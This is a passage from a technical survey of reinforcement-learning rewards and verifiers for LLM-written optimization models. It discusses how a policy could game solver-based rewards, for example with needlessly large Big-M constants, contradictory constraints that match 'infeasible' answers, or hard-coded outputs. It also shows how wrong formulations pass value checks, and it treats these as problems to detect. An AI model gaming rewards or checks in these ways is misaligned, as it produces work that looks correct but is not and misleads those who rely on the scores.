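The resulting model averaged 67.7%, and Ding and colleagues credit the voting stage with 3.1 to 6.4 percentage points. The gap between its accuracy in one attempt and its chance of at least one success in eight fell from 13% to 7%. If these figures describe the same runs, the chance of at least one success in eight barely changed. This is roughly what one would expect, because voting can make a policy more consistent on problems it already solves in most attempts but gives it no information about the others. The policy was tested on the same questions it trained on, so the 67.7% is also weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

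Voting works best when wrong samples make different mistakes. Even if 60% of samples are right and the rest all make the same mistake, a vote among 11 samples is right about 75% of the time, and a vote among 101 samples about 98%. If instead 60% of samples share the mistake, the vote picks the wrong answer at those same rates, so adding samples makes the error more likely. Programs from one model are likely to share misreadings, since they come from the same training and respond to the same ambiguous sentence. SIRL's ten roles may not add much variety, because all of them describe an expert in optimization and Python, and the first five are close to paraphrases of one another.

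Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to repeat the mistake. If most rollouts return 28.57, the vote makes that the reference, and the update reinforces the wrong rollouts, just as it would with a wrong stored label. The next vote on the same problem will probably favor 28.57 by a larger margin.

Another weakness of OR-R1 is that its vote excludes programs that report no solution. Suppose the golf course owns only 28 carts, which makes the problem infeasible. If six rollouts correctly report no solution and two omit the 60% limit and return 20 carts, 20 becomes the reference answer because only those two are counted.

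*StarOR* (2026) bases its reward on the vote and on whether the code runs, how robust the formulation is on test cases, and whether its structure is consistent. The extra checks should catch some mistakes that a vote misses, but none of them uses a known correct answer, so a misreading common to all the samples could still go undetected.

### Self-play grounded in a solver

OPT-Zero, the self-play system of Jiang and colleagues, uses one model in two roles. As the *Proposer*, the model writes a formulation, a program that solves it, and a story that describes the problem in words. Gurobi solves the formulation, and the result becomes the reference answer. In the answering role, the model sees only the story and has to recover the formulation and write its own code. Jiang and colleagues call this role the *Solver*, which could be confused with software like Gurobi.

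The Proposer's reward is a product of three factors:

Proposer reward = validity × correctness × structure

Validity is 1 if the formulation has a finite optimum and 0 otherwise. Correctness is 1 if the program reproduces that optimum and 0.3 if it doesn't. Structure ranges from 0.2 to 1 and rises with the number of variables used, the number of distinct constraints, and how much the constraints share variables. The targets for these quantities change as the model improves, so that the Proposer writes more complex problems over time.

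The reward for the answering role is

0.4 × formulation score + 0.6 × code score

Each score is 1 if the value matches. It is 0.3 if the value is wrong but the formulation solves or the code runs and prints a value. A rollout can therefore earn 0.3 for a formulation and a program that both work but solve the wrong problem.

When Jiang and colleagues replaced this partial credit with a binary reward and left the rest of the system unchanged, average accuracy fell from 81.6% to 68.0%, slightly below the 69.1% they got without training the answering role at all. The drop was largest on MAMO ComplexLP, from 58.6% to 24.3%. These results directly support partial credit and weaken the case for a binary answer term as the default, at least for a base model that starts with little skill and has to learn from problems it generates itself.

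The full OPT-Zero system trained for 15 rounds, which took about 73 hours on four H100 processors. It averaged 81.6% over six cleaned test sets, compared with 76.1% for SIRL and 83.9% for StepORLM, which trained on 50,000 problems prepared with help from experts and GPT-4o. This is a strong result for a system that used no outside training problems, although the 5% tolerance makes all these scores somewhat generous.

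Self-play guarantees that the reference answer is right for the Proposer's formulation, but not for the story. The prompt instructs the Proposer to make the two match exactly, but no factor in its reward checks that they do. For example, the Proposer might write the full golf-cart story but leave the 60% limit out of the formulation and the program. Gurobi and the program would both return 20, so the problem would pass as valid and correct. In the answering role, a rollout that correctly includes the limit would then get 29 and lose credit.

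Next, the model attempts each new problem eight times, and the system discards the problems that the model always or never solves. If all eight attempts return 29, the system discards this mislabeled problem. But if one attempt also omits the limit, the problem has a success rate of 12.5%. The system then classifies it as hard, and hard problems make up half of the training sample. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often stories and formulations disagree.

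One of their published examples suggests another weakness. In a problem from a late round, a city planner chooses among eight types of resources, and the story defines the binary variables, which leaves much less modeling for the answering role. The story also includes two constraints that each allow at most two choices from a group of two. These constraints exclude nothing, but the structure score would probably still count them because it removes only duplicates. A single example can't show whether this was common.

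### Rewarding problems for being hard

A self-play system needs problems that stay difficult as the policy improves, so it has to measure difficulty. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (Singla, Pareek and colleagues, 2026) measures it by the solver's effort. Its OptiScribe models write mixed-integer programs directly, without a story. Singla and colleagues contrast their approach with R-Zero, a self-play system that labels its questions by majority vote, which becomes less reliable as the questions get harder.

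An obvious measure of effort is the gap between a problem's true optimum and the optimum after dropping the whole-number requirement. A large gap often means a long search. But a policy can also widen the gap by writing the same problem badly. Suppose opening a depot costs 500 and customers need 90 units from it. A Big-M constraint, x ≤ My, links the number of units shipped, x, to the binary variable y, which is 1 if the depot opens. The true cost is 500 for any M of at least 90, but the gap depends on M:

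| Constraint | Value of y without the whole-number requirement | Cost | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x ≤ 90y | 1 | 500 | 0 |
| x ≤ 900y | 0.1 | 50 | 450 |
| x ≤ 9,000y | 0.01 | 5 | 495 |

The decision is the same in all three rows, so a reward based on the raw gap would be higher when the policy chooses a needlessly large constant.

Solvers can often repair this kind of weakness. Before branching, they simplify the problem and add *cuts*, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. Singla and colleagues therefore measure the gap after these steps, when the difficulty that remains is more likely to be real. They combine it with the number of nodes, or subproblems, that SCIP explores in its search:

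hardness = 0.25 × gap score + 0.75 × node score

The gap score reaches its maximum of 1 at a gap of 10%. The node score is log(nodes) ÷ log(5,000), also capped at 1. In the paper's worked example, a problem has a gap of 6.4% and needs 1,207 nodes, which gives a gap score of 0.643, a node score of 0.833 and a hardness of 0.786. Hardness makes up 70% of the reward, and the rest depends on whether the problem is close to the requested size and differs in structure from others in its group.

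A problem gets zero reward unless it passes several checks. It must have a finite optimum and an upper limit on every continuous variable, and its largest coefficient can be at most 10,000 times its smallest. It also can't use a single binary variable to switch off a sum of many continuous ones, a pattern that can make an easy problem look hard.

An earlier run without these precautions measured the gap before cuts and used the open-source solver HiGHS as the judge. The resulting problems relied on loose constraints of the forbidden kind and left 67–95% of their variables without an upper limit. HiGHS could solve at most 6% of the problems without branching, but SCIP and Gurobi solved between a third and more than half that way. The model had largely learned to write problems that were hard for HiGHS in particular. Replacing the constant M with a tighter valid value didn't change HiGHS's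 node counts, so the form of the constraints seems to have mattered more than the size of M. The run also used a different prompt from the main experiments, so it doesn't isolate the effect of measuring the gap before cuts.

With the final reward, the 12-billion-parameter model raised the median number of SCIP nodes by a factor of 1.7 to 5.0 on depot-location problems and 1.9 to 4.5 on a graph problem called max-cut. Its problems were also generally harder than the base model's for HiGHS and Gurobi, which were not used in this training. A third type, packing items into several containers, stayed easy for every model.

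OptiScribe doesn't describe its problems in words, so its output can't contain a mismatch between description and formulation. Anyone using that output as training data for optimization modeling would have to add a description and check that it matches the formulation.

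## Errors that a matching objective value hides

Many formulations can produce the same number as a correct reference answer. In the golf-cart problem, any rollout that returns 29 gets full reward, whatever its formulation.

### Wrong formulations that return 29

A fleet of n carts can include at most 0.6n golf carts, rounded down. Each golf cart carries three more guests than a pull cart would, so the most the fleet can carry is

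n + 3 × (0.6n, rounded down)

This comes to 76 guests for 28 carts, 80 for 29 and 84 for 30. Any number from 77 to 80 requires 29 carts, so a policy that misreads 80 as 77, 78 or 79 still earns full reward.

Other mistakes have the same effect. The table also shows what each formulation would return if the course reused it on a day with 82 guests.

| Formulation | 80 guests | 82 guests |
| --- | --- | --- |
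| Correct | 29 | 30 |
| Counts two guests too few | 29 | 29 |
| Reads the 60% limit as 64% | 29 | 29 |
| Requires the carts to carry exactly that many guests | 29 | 31 |
| Adds a limit of 17 golf carts | 29 | 31 |
| Declares only the pull carts as whole numbers | 29 | 29.5 |
| Omits the whole-number requirement for both | 28.57 | 29.29 |
| Omits the 60% limit | 20 | 21 |

With 80 guests, a strict comparison catches only the last two mistakes. With 82 guests it would catch all seven.

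Even for 80 guests, a matching objective value doesn't guarantee a usable plan. If the policy enters 77 guests instead of 80, the solver can return 16 golf carts and 13 pull carts. That fleet has the correct total of 29 carts but carries only 77 people. If the policy enters the limit on golf carts as 64% instead of 60%, the solver can return 18 golf carts and 11 pull carts. The total is still 29, but golf carts make up 62% of the fleet.

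Whether the comparison catches a mistake can depend on the data. Without the whole-number requirement, the smallest fleet is 5/14 of the number of guests. For 84 guests that is exactly 30 carts (18 golf carts and 12 pull carts), and the correct formulation gives the same answer. The comparison misses this mistake whenever the number of guests is a multiple of 14.

### Constraints that do not bind

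Most of the hidden mistakes in the table change or add a constraint without changing the optimal value. In a minimization problem, an extra constraint raises the optimal value unless at least one optimal solution already satisfies it. If the policy omits a constraint, the optimal value stays the same unless that constraint was excluding a better solution.

In a linear program, a constraint with room to spare at the best solution can be dropped without changing the optimal value. This can fail when variables must be whole numbers. In the golf-cart problem, dropping the 60% limit on golf carts cuts the optimal value from 29 to 20, even though golf carts make up only 58.6% of the fleet in the best solution with the limit.

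*ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a car factory to illustrate an added constraint. A sedan earns $30 and takes one labor-hour, and an SUV earns $50 and takes two. The wrong formulation adds a limit of 40 cars. The paper mistakenly says that both formulations earn $2,000 with 80 labor-hours. The correct one would earn $2,400 by building 80 sedans, so comparing objective values would reveal the added limit. The example works with 40 labor-hours, where both formulations build 40 sedans and earn $1,200.

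Missing constraints are often ones that the problem text never states. In *Opt-Verifier*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini how much water a network of pipes could carry from one reservoir to another. The model left out the constraint that the water entering each reservoir along the way must equal the water leaving it. It included the constraint when they prompted it to formulate a maximum flow problem, the standard problem of this type.

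This omission often changes the objective value, but not always. Suppose the objective measures the water leaving the first reservoir, which has two outgoing pipes with capacities of 4 and 6, and the rest of the network can carry much more. The maximum is 10 with or without the missing rule, but without it the solver's plan may let water disappear partway through the network.

*Peering Inside the Black Box* (Refai and Ahmed, 2025) describes a case from a problem about assigning aircraft to routes. A language model's answer matched the best possible cost exactly, although it contained only two of the four required constraints. It included the limits on available aircraft and the demand on each route, but omitted the capacity constraint and the one restricting certain variables to 0 or 1.

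### Constant objectives and infeasible problems

In some tasks, the solver only has to determine whether a solution exists. The objective is then a constant, usually 0, so the solver returns the same value for every feasible formulation. Wang and colleagues describe a company that must choose sites to serve all its customers within a budget. The wrong formulation requires each customer's total coverage to be at least 0.5 instead of at least 1.

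This mistake matters only if a site can cover part of a customer's demand. If every site covers a customer either fully or not at all, total coverage is a whole number, and the two thresholds have the same effect. Suppose each of two depots can meet 60% of a town's demand. The correct formulation requires opening both, while the wrong one allows opening just one. If the budget allows both depots, both formulations return 0, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The comparison would catch it only if the budget allowed just one depot, because the correct formulation would then be infeasible.

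A reference answer can also be a solver status, such as "infeasible". In another example from Wang and colleagues, the car factory has 10 labor-hours and must build at least 20 sedans, which is impossible. A wrong formulation instead requires 5 sedans and 7 SUVs, which would take 19 labor-hours. Both formulations are infeasible, so OMSO's rule would give both full reward.

The same can happen if the golf course owns only 28 carts. The correct formulation is then infeasible, but a formulation that omits the whole-number requirement is infeasible too, because it needs at least 28.57 carts. A formulation that reads the 60% limit as 40% is also infeasible, because it needs 38. Without the 28-cart limit, a strict comparison with the correct minimum of 29 would have caught both errors.

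A policy could easily exploit this by writing a program with the constraints x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 0, which would earn full reward on every problem whose stored answer is "infeasible". This probably mattered little for OMSO, since *Execution-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Optimization Modeling* describes the stored training answers as optimal objective values. It would matter more in a dataset with many infeasible problems.

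### Loose tolerances and mismatched code

A value of 28.57, which is 1.5% too low, passes OMSO's 5% test tolerance but fails its 0.01% training tolerance. Guan and colleagues also ran some tests with a 0.01% tolerance, which would reject this value.

A strict relative tolerance doesn't catch a missing integer requirement when the answer is very large. For a festival with 80,000 guests, the correct formulation gives 28,572 carts and the fractional one gives about 28,571.43. The difference is 0.002%, so even OMSO's training rule accepts the fractional answer. The organizers could round up, but the formulation would still be wrong on a day with 80 guests.

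The code may also differ from the formulation that the policy wrote in its reasoning, and OMSO runs only the code. For example, a policy might correctly write that both kinds of cart come in whole numbers, then declare only the pull carts as integers in the program. Gurobi treats variables as continuous by default, but the result is still 29, as the table above shows. If instead the written formulation is wrong and the code is right, the update makes both more likely.

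*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists further errors that a matching objective value can hide. The written formulation may turn "exactly two" into "at most two", or leave out a cost that happens to be zero in the test data. The code may omit a whole family of constraints or create them for only some of the items. In unusual cases, the code can minimize where it should maximize without changing the reported value.

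### How often a matching answer is wrong

OptArgus uses language models to find such errors. To test it, Li and colleagues collected 484 problems from five test sets. Six specialists confirmed that each problem was clear and its reference answer correct. Thirteen language models then answered every problem, and specialists judged each formulation and program by hand.

Across all 13 models, 4,788 of the 6,292 answers matched the reference value. The specialists judged 580 (12%) of these matching answers wrong. They found 2,084 wrong answers in total, so a check on the value alone would have accepted 28% of them.

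The rates vary widely between models. This table shows seven of the 13:

| Model | Value matches | Fully correct | Wrong among matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIRL, 7 billion parameters | 90.3% | 71.9% | 20.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.5% | 81.2% | 5.1% |
| OptMATH, 7 billion parameters | 83.1% | 71.1% | 14.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.2% | 79.3% | 1.0% |
| ORLM, 8 billion parameters | 73.1% | 50.4% | 31.1% |
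| Qwen3-32B | 70.9% | 53.5% | 24.5% |

SIRL, the model that Chen and colleagues trained with solver rewards, ranks first of the 13 models on matching objective values but seventh on fully correct answers. A company that chose by the usual accuracy score would pick SIRL over Kimi-K2.5, even though SIRL produces a wrong formulation almost twice as often.

These problems are mostly easy. Nearly half come from MAMO EasyLP and only ten from IndustryOR. Li and colleagues left out some stronger commercial models because those models would have made too few mistakes to study. The rates could differ considerably on harder problems.

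Errors in the variables were the most common, affecting 1,126 answers. The code departed from the written formulation in 675 answers, the constraints had errors in 571, and the objective had errors in 92. An answer can have more than one of these problems. The counts include answers with the wrong objective value, so they don't show which errors a matching value is most likely to hide.

### Constraint errors before and after training

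Guan and colleagues had annotators check OMSO's answers to 516 OptiBench problems and assign each answer to a single class. Training reduced errors in the variables from 34 answers (6.59%) to 4 (0.78%). Errors in the constraints fell only from 93 answers (18.02%) to 83 (16.09%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The annotators also judged the reasoning about constraints correct in 24.6% of answers before training and 26.4% after. They rated 63.4% of the trained model's answers fully correct, but the gap between 63.4% and 26.4% is not an estimate of hidden errors, because the two measures are defined differently. The reasoning score also counts restrictions that the text leaves implicit and the answer fails to mention, even if the code respects them. For example, Gurobi assumes that a variable can't be negative unless the program sets a different lower bound.

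Outcome rewards would produce this pattern if wrong variables usually changed the objective value and wrong constraints often didn't. But constraints may also be harder to learn, and the annotation can't separate the two explanations because it doesn't record how many wrong formulations had matching values. On OptiBench as a whole, 63.0% of the trained model's answers matched, and the annotators judged 63.4% fully correct, but some matching answers may have been wrong and some correct ones may not have matched.

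Liu and colleagues also found that missing constraints account for 37.3% of errors on NL4OPT and 20.0% on MAMO ComplexLP. They point out that most systems start debugging only when the code crashes, so these systems don't recheck a formulation that is missing a constraint but still runs.

Their own system asks language models to review both the formulation and its solution. The table shows the share of real modeling errors that each review detected:

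| Error in | Review of the formulation | Review of the solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variables | 83% | 95% |
| Constraints | 67% | 79% |
| Objective | 89% | 94% |
| Parameters | — | 72% |

A language model reading the formulation missed a third of the constraint errors, so these errors are hard to spot even for a reviewer that checks more than the objective value.

Refai and Ahmed score each part of a formulation separately. Constraint *recall* is the share of the required constraints that the answer contains, and constraint *precision* is the share of the answer's constraints that are required. The aircraft answer contained two of the four required constraints and one that was not in the reference formulation, so its recall is 2/4 and its precision is 2/3. For constraints that appear in both formulations, the method also substitutes 100 random sets of values into each version and measures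 how far the results differ. This can reveal a wrong coefficient that would otherwise look like a match.

One study tested GPT-5, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek Math on four problems with six prompts. On the aircraft problem, one of DeepSeek Math's answers had the correct objective value but a recall of only 0.66. With another prompt, the same model included every required constraint but missed the optimal value by 45%, and half the constraints it included didn't belong. Checking only the component scores or only the objective value can therefore miss errors that the other would reveal.

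Component scores can also penalize harmless differences. The unwanted constraint in the aircraft answer only required quantities to be nonnegative. Llama 3.1 lost precision for similar additions to a knapsack problem that didn't change which solutions were feasible. Four problems are too few to show how common these errors are, but Refai and Ahmed do show that a formulation can miss half its constraints and still get a perfect score for its objective value.

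### Correct formulations that the comparison rejects

The comparison can also reject a correct formulation, for example because its units differ. With 80 labor-hours, the car factory's best revenue is $2,400. A formulation that measures revenue in thousands of dollars yields the same decisions but returns 2.4, so it gets no reward for its answer.

A similar problem arises with software that can only minimize. The program has to minimize the negative of revenue and then change the sign back. If it omits the last step, it prints −2,400, even though the formulation is sound. Rejecting such answers is defensible if the task asked for revenue in dollars, but the reward doesn't indicate that only the reporting was wrong.

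Ambiguous text is harder to deal with. The golf-cart problem says that a golf cart carries four people. If a staff member has to drive each cart, only three guests fit, and the course needs 37 carts. The dataset's author presumably meant that guests drive themselves, which gives 29, but assuming a staff driver is also reasonable. Training with 29 as the only accepted answer teaches the policy to guess the author's reading.

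The solver can also fail on a correct formulation. Wang and colleagues note that small changes in the data can cause a solver to fail or stop at an inferior solution, which then looks like a modeling error. Large problems may also take too long. Liu and colleagues enlarged a set of test problems to an average of about 18,800 variables and 33,600 constraints, and solving them often took more than 1,000 seconds. OMSO's 10-second limit would reject correct formulations of problems like these. Liu and colleagues judged the answers by solving small versions of the problems and inspecting the modeling logic by hand.

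Careful selection of problems may remove most of these rejections. In the study by Li and colleagues, the published counts imply that the specialists judged none of the 1,504 answers with wrong values to be fully correct. The specialists may have treated a wrong value as disqualifying in itself, but they had also excluded unclear problems and wrong reference answers beforehand. Even with these precautions, 580 wrong answers had matching values.

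### Did training make hidden errors more common?

Li and colleagues did not test the model that SIRL started from, so SIRL's 20.4% does not establish that training on objective values teaches a policy to write wrong formulations that happen to match. ORLM, which learned from worked solutions without solver rewards, had a higher rate of 31.1%, and Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, had 24.5%.

The closest comparison is with the 7-billion-parameter OptMATH model, which comes from the same Qwen2.5 family as SIRL but was trained on worked examples. Its rate was 14.4%. The six-point difference may come from reinforcement learning, but the two models also had different training problems and answer formats.

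Guan and colleagues compared a model before and after training and found slightly fewer constraint errors afterwards. This is some evidence against a large overall increase in wrong constraints, but it doesn't show whether a larger share of the remaining errors came with a matching objective value.

None of these studies tracks the hacked share during training with a solver. A direct test would be to save copies of the policy at several points in training, collect the answers that the verifier accepts from each copy, and have specialists judge the formulations. Guan and colleagues could partly test this with the answers they have already annotated, by counting how many of the 93 constraint errors before training and the 83 after it were in answers with a matching objective value.

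## Stronger checks for optimization models

A verifier that checks more than a single objective value needs more solver time, more reference material or both. These checks range from a few extra solver runs, which take milliseconds on small problems, to machine-checked proofs, which take several minutes per answer.

### Solving again with changed data

Five mistakes in the golf-cart problem return the correct 29 carts for 80 guests. Running the same formulations with 82 guests exposes all five, but not every second number works so well:

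| Formulation | 84 guests | 160 guests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 30 | 58 |
| Counts two guests too few | 30 | 57 |
| Reads the 60% limit as 64% | 30 | 55 |
| Requires the carts to carry exactly that many guests | 30 | 58 |
| Adds a limit of 17 golf carts | 33 | 109 |
| Declares only the pull carts as whole numbers | 30 | 57.25 |

Only the added limit changes the answer with 84 guests, while every mistake except the exact-capacity requirement changes it with 160. Several runs with varied data are therefore safer than one. The new data must also leave the problem solvable. When Wang and colleagues tried random data, they could not compare objective values for more than 60% of the formulations because of infeasibility.

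This check requires a program that takes its data as input. OMSO puts the numbers in the problem text, so the policy can write 80 into its code, and a harness that tries to change the number of guests afterward may change the wrong number. If the program reads the number of guests from a file, the harness can run it unchanged for 80, 82 or 160. Changing the number of guests also exposes a program that only prints 29, and the formulation "minimize z, subject to z ≥ 29", because both still return 29. Putting 82 in the prompt and asking again would test a new answer instead of the original one.

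Some errors still go undetected. Tests miss an unnecessary limit of 500 carts unless the test data include a very large crowd, and a program that tries every combination of carts can pass without containing a formulation.

Each new set of data needs its own reference answer, so the trainer needs a trusted formulation that accepts the same data. Bench4Opt, a dataset by Wang and colleagues, provides such a formulation and a separate data file for each of its 394 problems. Running each of the 512 programs in an OMSO update on five sets of data would take 2,560 solver runs. That is practical for small problems, but not for problems that take minutes to solve.

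### Tests that need no reference answer

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, test formulations on new data without knowing the right answer. They label each number in the text with its role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost, and then check whether the result changes as optimization theory guarantees it should. For example, more guests can never reduce the smallest possible fleet, and zero guests should need zero carts. The exact-capacity mistake fails the first test because it returns 31 carts for 82 guests but 30 for 84. A program with 80 written into its code fails the second, but a program that misreads 60% as 64% passes both.

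Li and Hai measured what the tests catch with mutation testing, introducing single errors into 326 correct formulations. *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (2025) also borrows this technique from software engineering. Li and Hai's tests flagged none of the correct formulations. They caught 44.5% of the errors with a correct description of the problem's structure, and 29.2% with only the role labels and the formulation. Without the structural description, they never caught a missing constraint. With it, they caught 40.4% of the 1,321 serious errors that left the optimal value unchanged. A full set of tests takes about 25 solver calls and 0.014 seconds, so it could run on every rollout.

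The tests avoid false alarms only when the role labels are correct. When a language model supplied the labels, the tests flagged 155 of 562 answers that had the right objective value. Li and Hai traced 77% of these flags to labeling mistakes and the rest to real defects.

A cruder test from an earlier system, ReLoop, catches more errors but raises far more false alarms. It changes a number drastically and flags the formulation if the objective value moves by less than 5%. On a sample of 132 altered formulations, Li and Hai's version of this test flagged 78.8%, compared with 47.7% for their own tests. But it also flagged 54.9% of the 326 correct formulations, because changing a limit that the solution doesn't reach may not affect the objective value. ReLoop can still miss most errors of one kind, in which a language model's formulation allows decisions it should exclude. *ORSMT* (2026) used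 a logic solver to identify 1,114 such formulations. ReLoop returned a result for 1,109 of them and passed 1,090.

A harness can also test a formulation against particular plans. A fleet of 18 golf carts and 11 pull carts can carry 83 guests, but it breaks the 60% limit. If the harness fixes the variables at these values, the correct formulation becomes infeasible, while the one with a 64% limit stays feasible. A fleet of 18 golf carts and 12 pull carts satisfies every requirement, so a formulation that rejects it contains an unwarranted constraint. VRPCoder, a system that writes vehicle-routing programs, uses plans of both kinds, and Li and Hai report that it also used this verifier as a training reward. The harness needs a record of which variable represents which quantity, and someone has to prepare the plans.

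### Comparing features of the LP file

An LP file shows whether the program minimizes or maximizes, how many variables of each type it has, and how many constraints it has. The correct golf-cart formulation minimizes and has two integer variables and two constraints. Comparing these features with those of a trusted formulation can reveal a missing integer requirement or a missing or added constraint without running the solver again. The comparison doesn't catch a wrong number, such as 64% instead of 60%.

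The comparison can also reject valid formulations. For example, a policy might add a third variable for the total number of carts and a constraint setting it equal to x + y. The formulation would still be correct, but neither count would match.

The features are therefore more useful as evidence than as a pass-or-fail test. In SIRL, Chen and colleagues use them to weight votes and award a bonus. *Beyond Verified Answers* (2026) uses LP structure to decide which parts of an answer a training signal should affect. This helps because the group-relative advantage gives every token in a rollout the same credit, so it can't show which modeling choice was wrong.

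### Comparing formulations as graphs

ORGEval, the method of Wang and colleagues, compares every coefficient. It turns a formulation into a graph with a node for each variable and each constraint. A variable's node records its coefficient in the objective and whether it must be a whole number. A constraint's node records the right-hand side and whether the constraint is ≤, ≥ or =. An edge connects each variable to each constraint that contains it, and the edge's weight is the variable's coefficient in that constraint. In the golf-cart graph, the capacity node is labeled "≥ 80" and connects to the golf-cart variable with weight 4 and to the pull-cart variable with weight 1.

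Two formulations match if renaming and reordering the nodes of one graph produces the other. All the golf-cart mistakes change a label, a weight or the number of nodes, so this comparison detects them even with 80 guests.

No known algorithm answers this question quickly for every pair of graphs. ORGEval uses a fast approximation, the Weisfeiler–Lehman test. The test gives nodes with the same label the same color, then repeatedly updates each node's color using the colors of its neighbors and the edge weights. If the two graphs end up with different sets of colors, the formulations differ, but they may also differ when the colors match.

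Symmetric problems cause this failure. Suppose a building has six junctions, and every corridor between two junctions needs a camera at one or both ends. Three cameras are enough if the corridors form a single ring, but two separate triangles need four. In both formulations, every variable (a junction) appears in two constraints (corridors), and every constraint contains two variables. The test therefore gives all the variables one color and all the constraints another, so it can't distinguish the two buildings.

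Wang and colleagues prove that the test gives the right answer if both graphs are *symmetric decomposable*. To check this, ORGEval sets aside every node whose color no other node shares. The remaining nodes must split into groups that have no edges between them and contain the same colors, each exactly once. The camera graphs fail because any groups with the right colors would have edges between them.

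If the colors match but the rollout's graph fails this condition, ORGEval rejects the rollout. The reference formulation must therefore meet the condition too, as all those in Bench4Opt do, or ORGEval would reject even an exact copy of it.

A larger problem for training is that ORGEval accepts only renaming and reordering. The golf-cart limit can be written as x ≤ 0.6(x + y) or as y ≥ (2/3)x. These allow the same fleets but have different coefficients, so they don't match under the published definition. *SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026) ran the graph test without ORGEval's extra condition on pairs of formulations with known answers. The test rejected 98.5% of the 729 invalid reformulations but accepted only 45% of the 1,449 valid ones.

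Wang and colleagues report 100% consistency for ORGEval, meaning that its verdicts did not change across five random sets of data. This figure does not measure accuracy against human judgments. ORGEval is fast because it never solves the problem. It averaged 0.21 seconds on problems that take a solver about an hour, and 32 seconds on much larger ones that no solver has yet solved. It could run on every rollout of an ordinary training set, but a policy trained this way would have to learn the reference author's style as well as correct modeling.

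### Mapping variables and proving equivalence

EquivaMap, by Zhai and colleagues, allows a formulation to be written differently from the reference. A language model proposes a formula that converts the variables of the new formulation into those of the reference. For example, if a rollout uses the total number of carts, n, and the number of golf carts, x, the formula for pull carts is y = n − x. The harness then solves the new formulation, converts its solution, and checks that the result is feasible and optimal in the reference formulation.

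This check accepts rescaled objectives, such as revenue in thousands of dollars, but it examines only one solution for one set of data. With 80 guests, four of the five hidden golf-cart mistakes still give the correct fleet of 17 golf carts and 12 pull carts, so EquivaMap would pass them. It would catch the 64% mistake only if the solver happened to return 18 golf carts and 11 pull carts, a fleet that is equally good under the wrong limit.

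SOVER, the method of Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, examines every feasible solution. It also starts with a language model's mapping, but then gives two questions to Z3, a logic solver:

- Is there a solution that one formulation allows and the other forbids?
- Are there two solutions that the objectives rank differently?

If Z3 proves that the answer to both questions is no, the two formulations have the same best solutions. Otherwise it can supply a counterexample, such as the fleet of 18 and 11 for the 64% mistake. All five hidden mistakes change which fleets are allowed, so a counterexample exists for each.

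SOVER gave the right verdict on 2,173 of 2,178 pairs of linear and mixed-integer formulations, compared with 1,935 for EquivaMap. It averaged 7.07 seconds per pair. Z3 took 0.03 seconds of that, and the language model's mapping took almost all the rest. A trainer could save much of this time by telling the policy which variables to use, although that would again restrict how it can model the problem.

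This proof can still reject a useful formulation. A policy might add the constraint x + y ≤ 80 because 80 pull carts could carry everyone. The best fleet stays the same, but the reference also allows 100 pull carts, so Z3 would report a mismatch. A mistake in the mapping can also make a correct formulation fail. SOVER expands repeated constraints to a fixed size, so its certificate covers only that size. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal also warn that logic solvers may become very slow on industrial problems.

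In *FLARE* (Robbins, Lawless and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent translates two formulations into Lean and tries to prove that they are equivalent for every possible set of data. The proof must show that solutions can be converted in each direction without changing their ranking. Covering every set of data matters when a formulation fails only at certain problem sizes. For example, Robbins and colleagues found an AI-generated constraint for the traveling-salesman problem that forbids three-city loops through the first city. The constraint is harmless with more than three cities, but it makes a three-city problem infeasible.

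They compared four methods on 54 pairs of formulations, 12 of them invalid:

| Method | Right verdicts | Time per pair | Cost per pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective value on one set of data | 83.3% | 2.1 s | — |
| EquivaMap | 81.5% | 6.1 s | $0.026 |
| FLARE, with a Lean proof | 100% | 411 s | $1.18 |
| FLARE-NL, a language model's verdict without a proof | 100% | 13.9 s | $0.048 |

At these prices, Lean proofs for all 512 rollouts in an OMSO update would cost about $600. A failed proof attempt is also inconclusive, because the agent may have missed a valid proof. FLARE's accuracy fell to 79.6% when DeepSeek V4 Pro replaced Claude Opus 5.

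*ModelEquivBench* (2026) checks several relations between two formulations separately instead of giving a single verdict. It certifies an answer for each relation, or leaves the relation unresolved if it can't. This is more informative for evaluation, but a trainer would still have to decide what reward to give an unresolved result.

### Audits by language models

A language model can also compare a formulation directly with the problem text, without a reference formulation. In Li and colleagues' OptArgus system, a coordinating agent sends each answer to specialist agents for the objective, variables, constraints and code. The system then merges their findings and removes duplicates.

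On 484 correct answers, OptArgus raised at least one false alarm in 14.7% of cases, compared with 51.7% for a single agent that did the whole audit. On 1,266 answers with one deliberate error each, its leading diagnosis named the right category 76.7% of the time and the exact type 40.3%. It did less well on the 6,292 answers that language models had produced naturally. There it achieved an F1 score of 0.617, against 0.521 for the single agent. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of wrong answers found, and its maximum is 1.)

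In Opt-Verifier, by Liu and colleagues, one agent translates the structure of the finished formulation back into words, and another compares this description with the structure drawn from the original text. A second pair of agents explains the solver's solution in practical terms and looks for absurdities, such as more water leaving a reservoir than enters it. Liu and colleagues report precision of 83–92% for the structural review and 86–93% for the review of solutions. These figures give little assurance about false alarms, because the test included nine corrupted formulations for every correct one, and a reviewer that flagged everything would have reached 90% precision.

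Li and Hai tested simpler judges, which read the problem and the formulation and give a verdict, on 132 altered formulations and 60 correct ones:

| Judge | Altered formulations flagged | Correct formulations flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7-billion-parameter version | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, one verdict | 91.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, vote of five | 93.2% | 11.7% |

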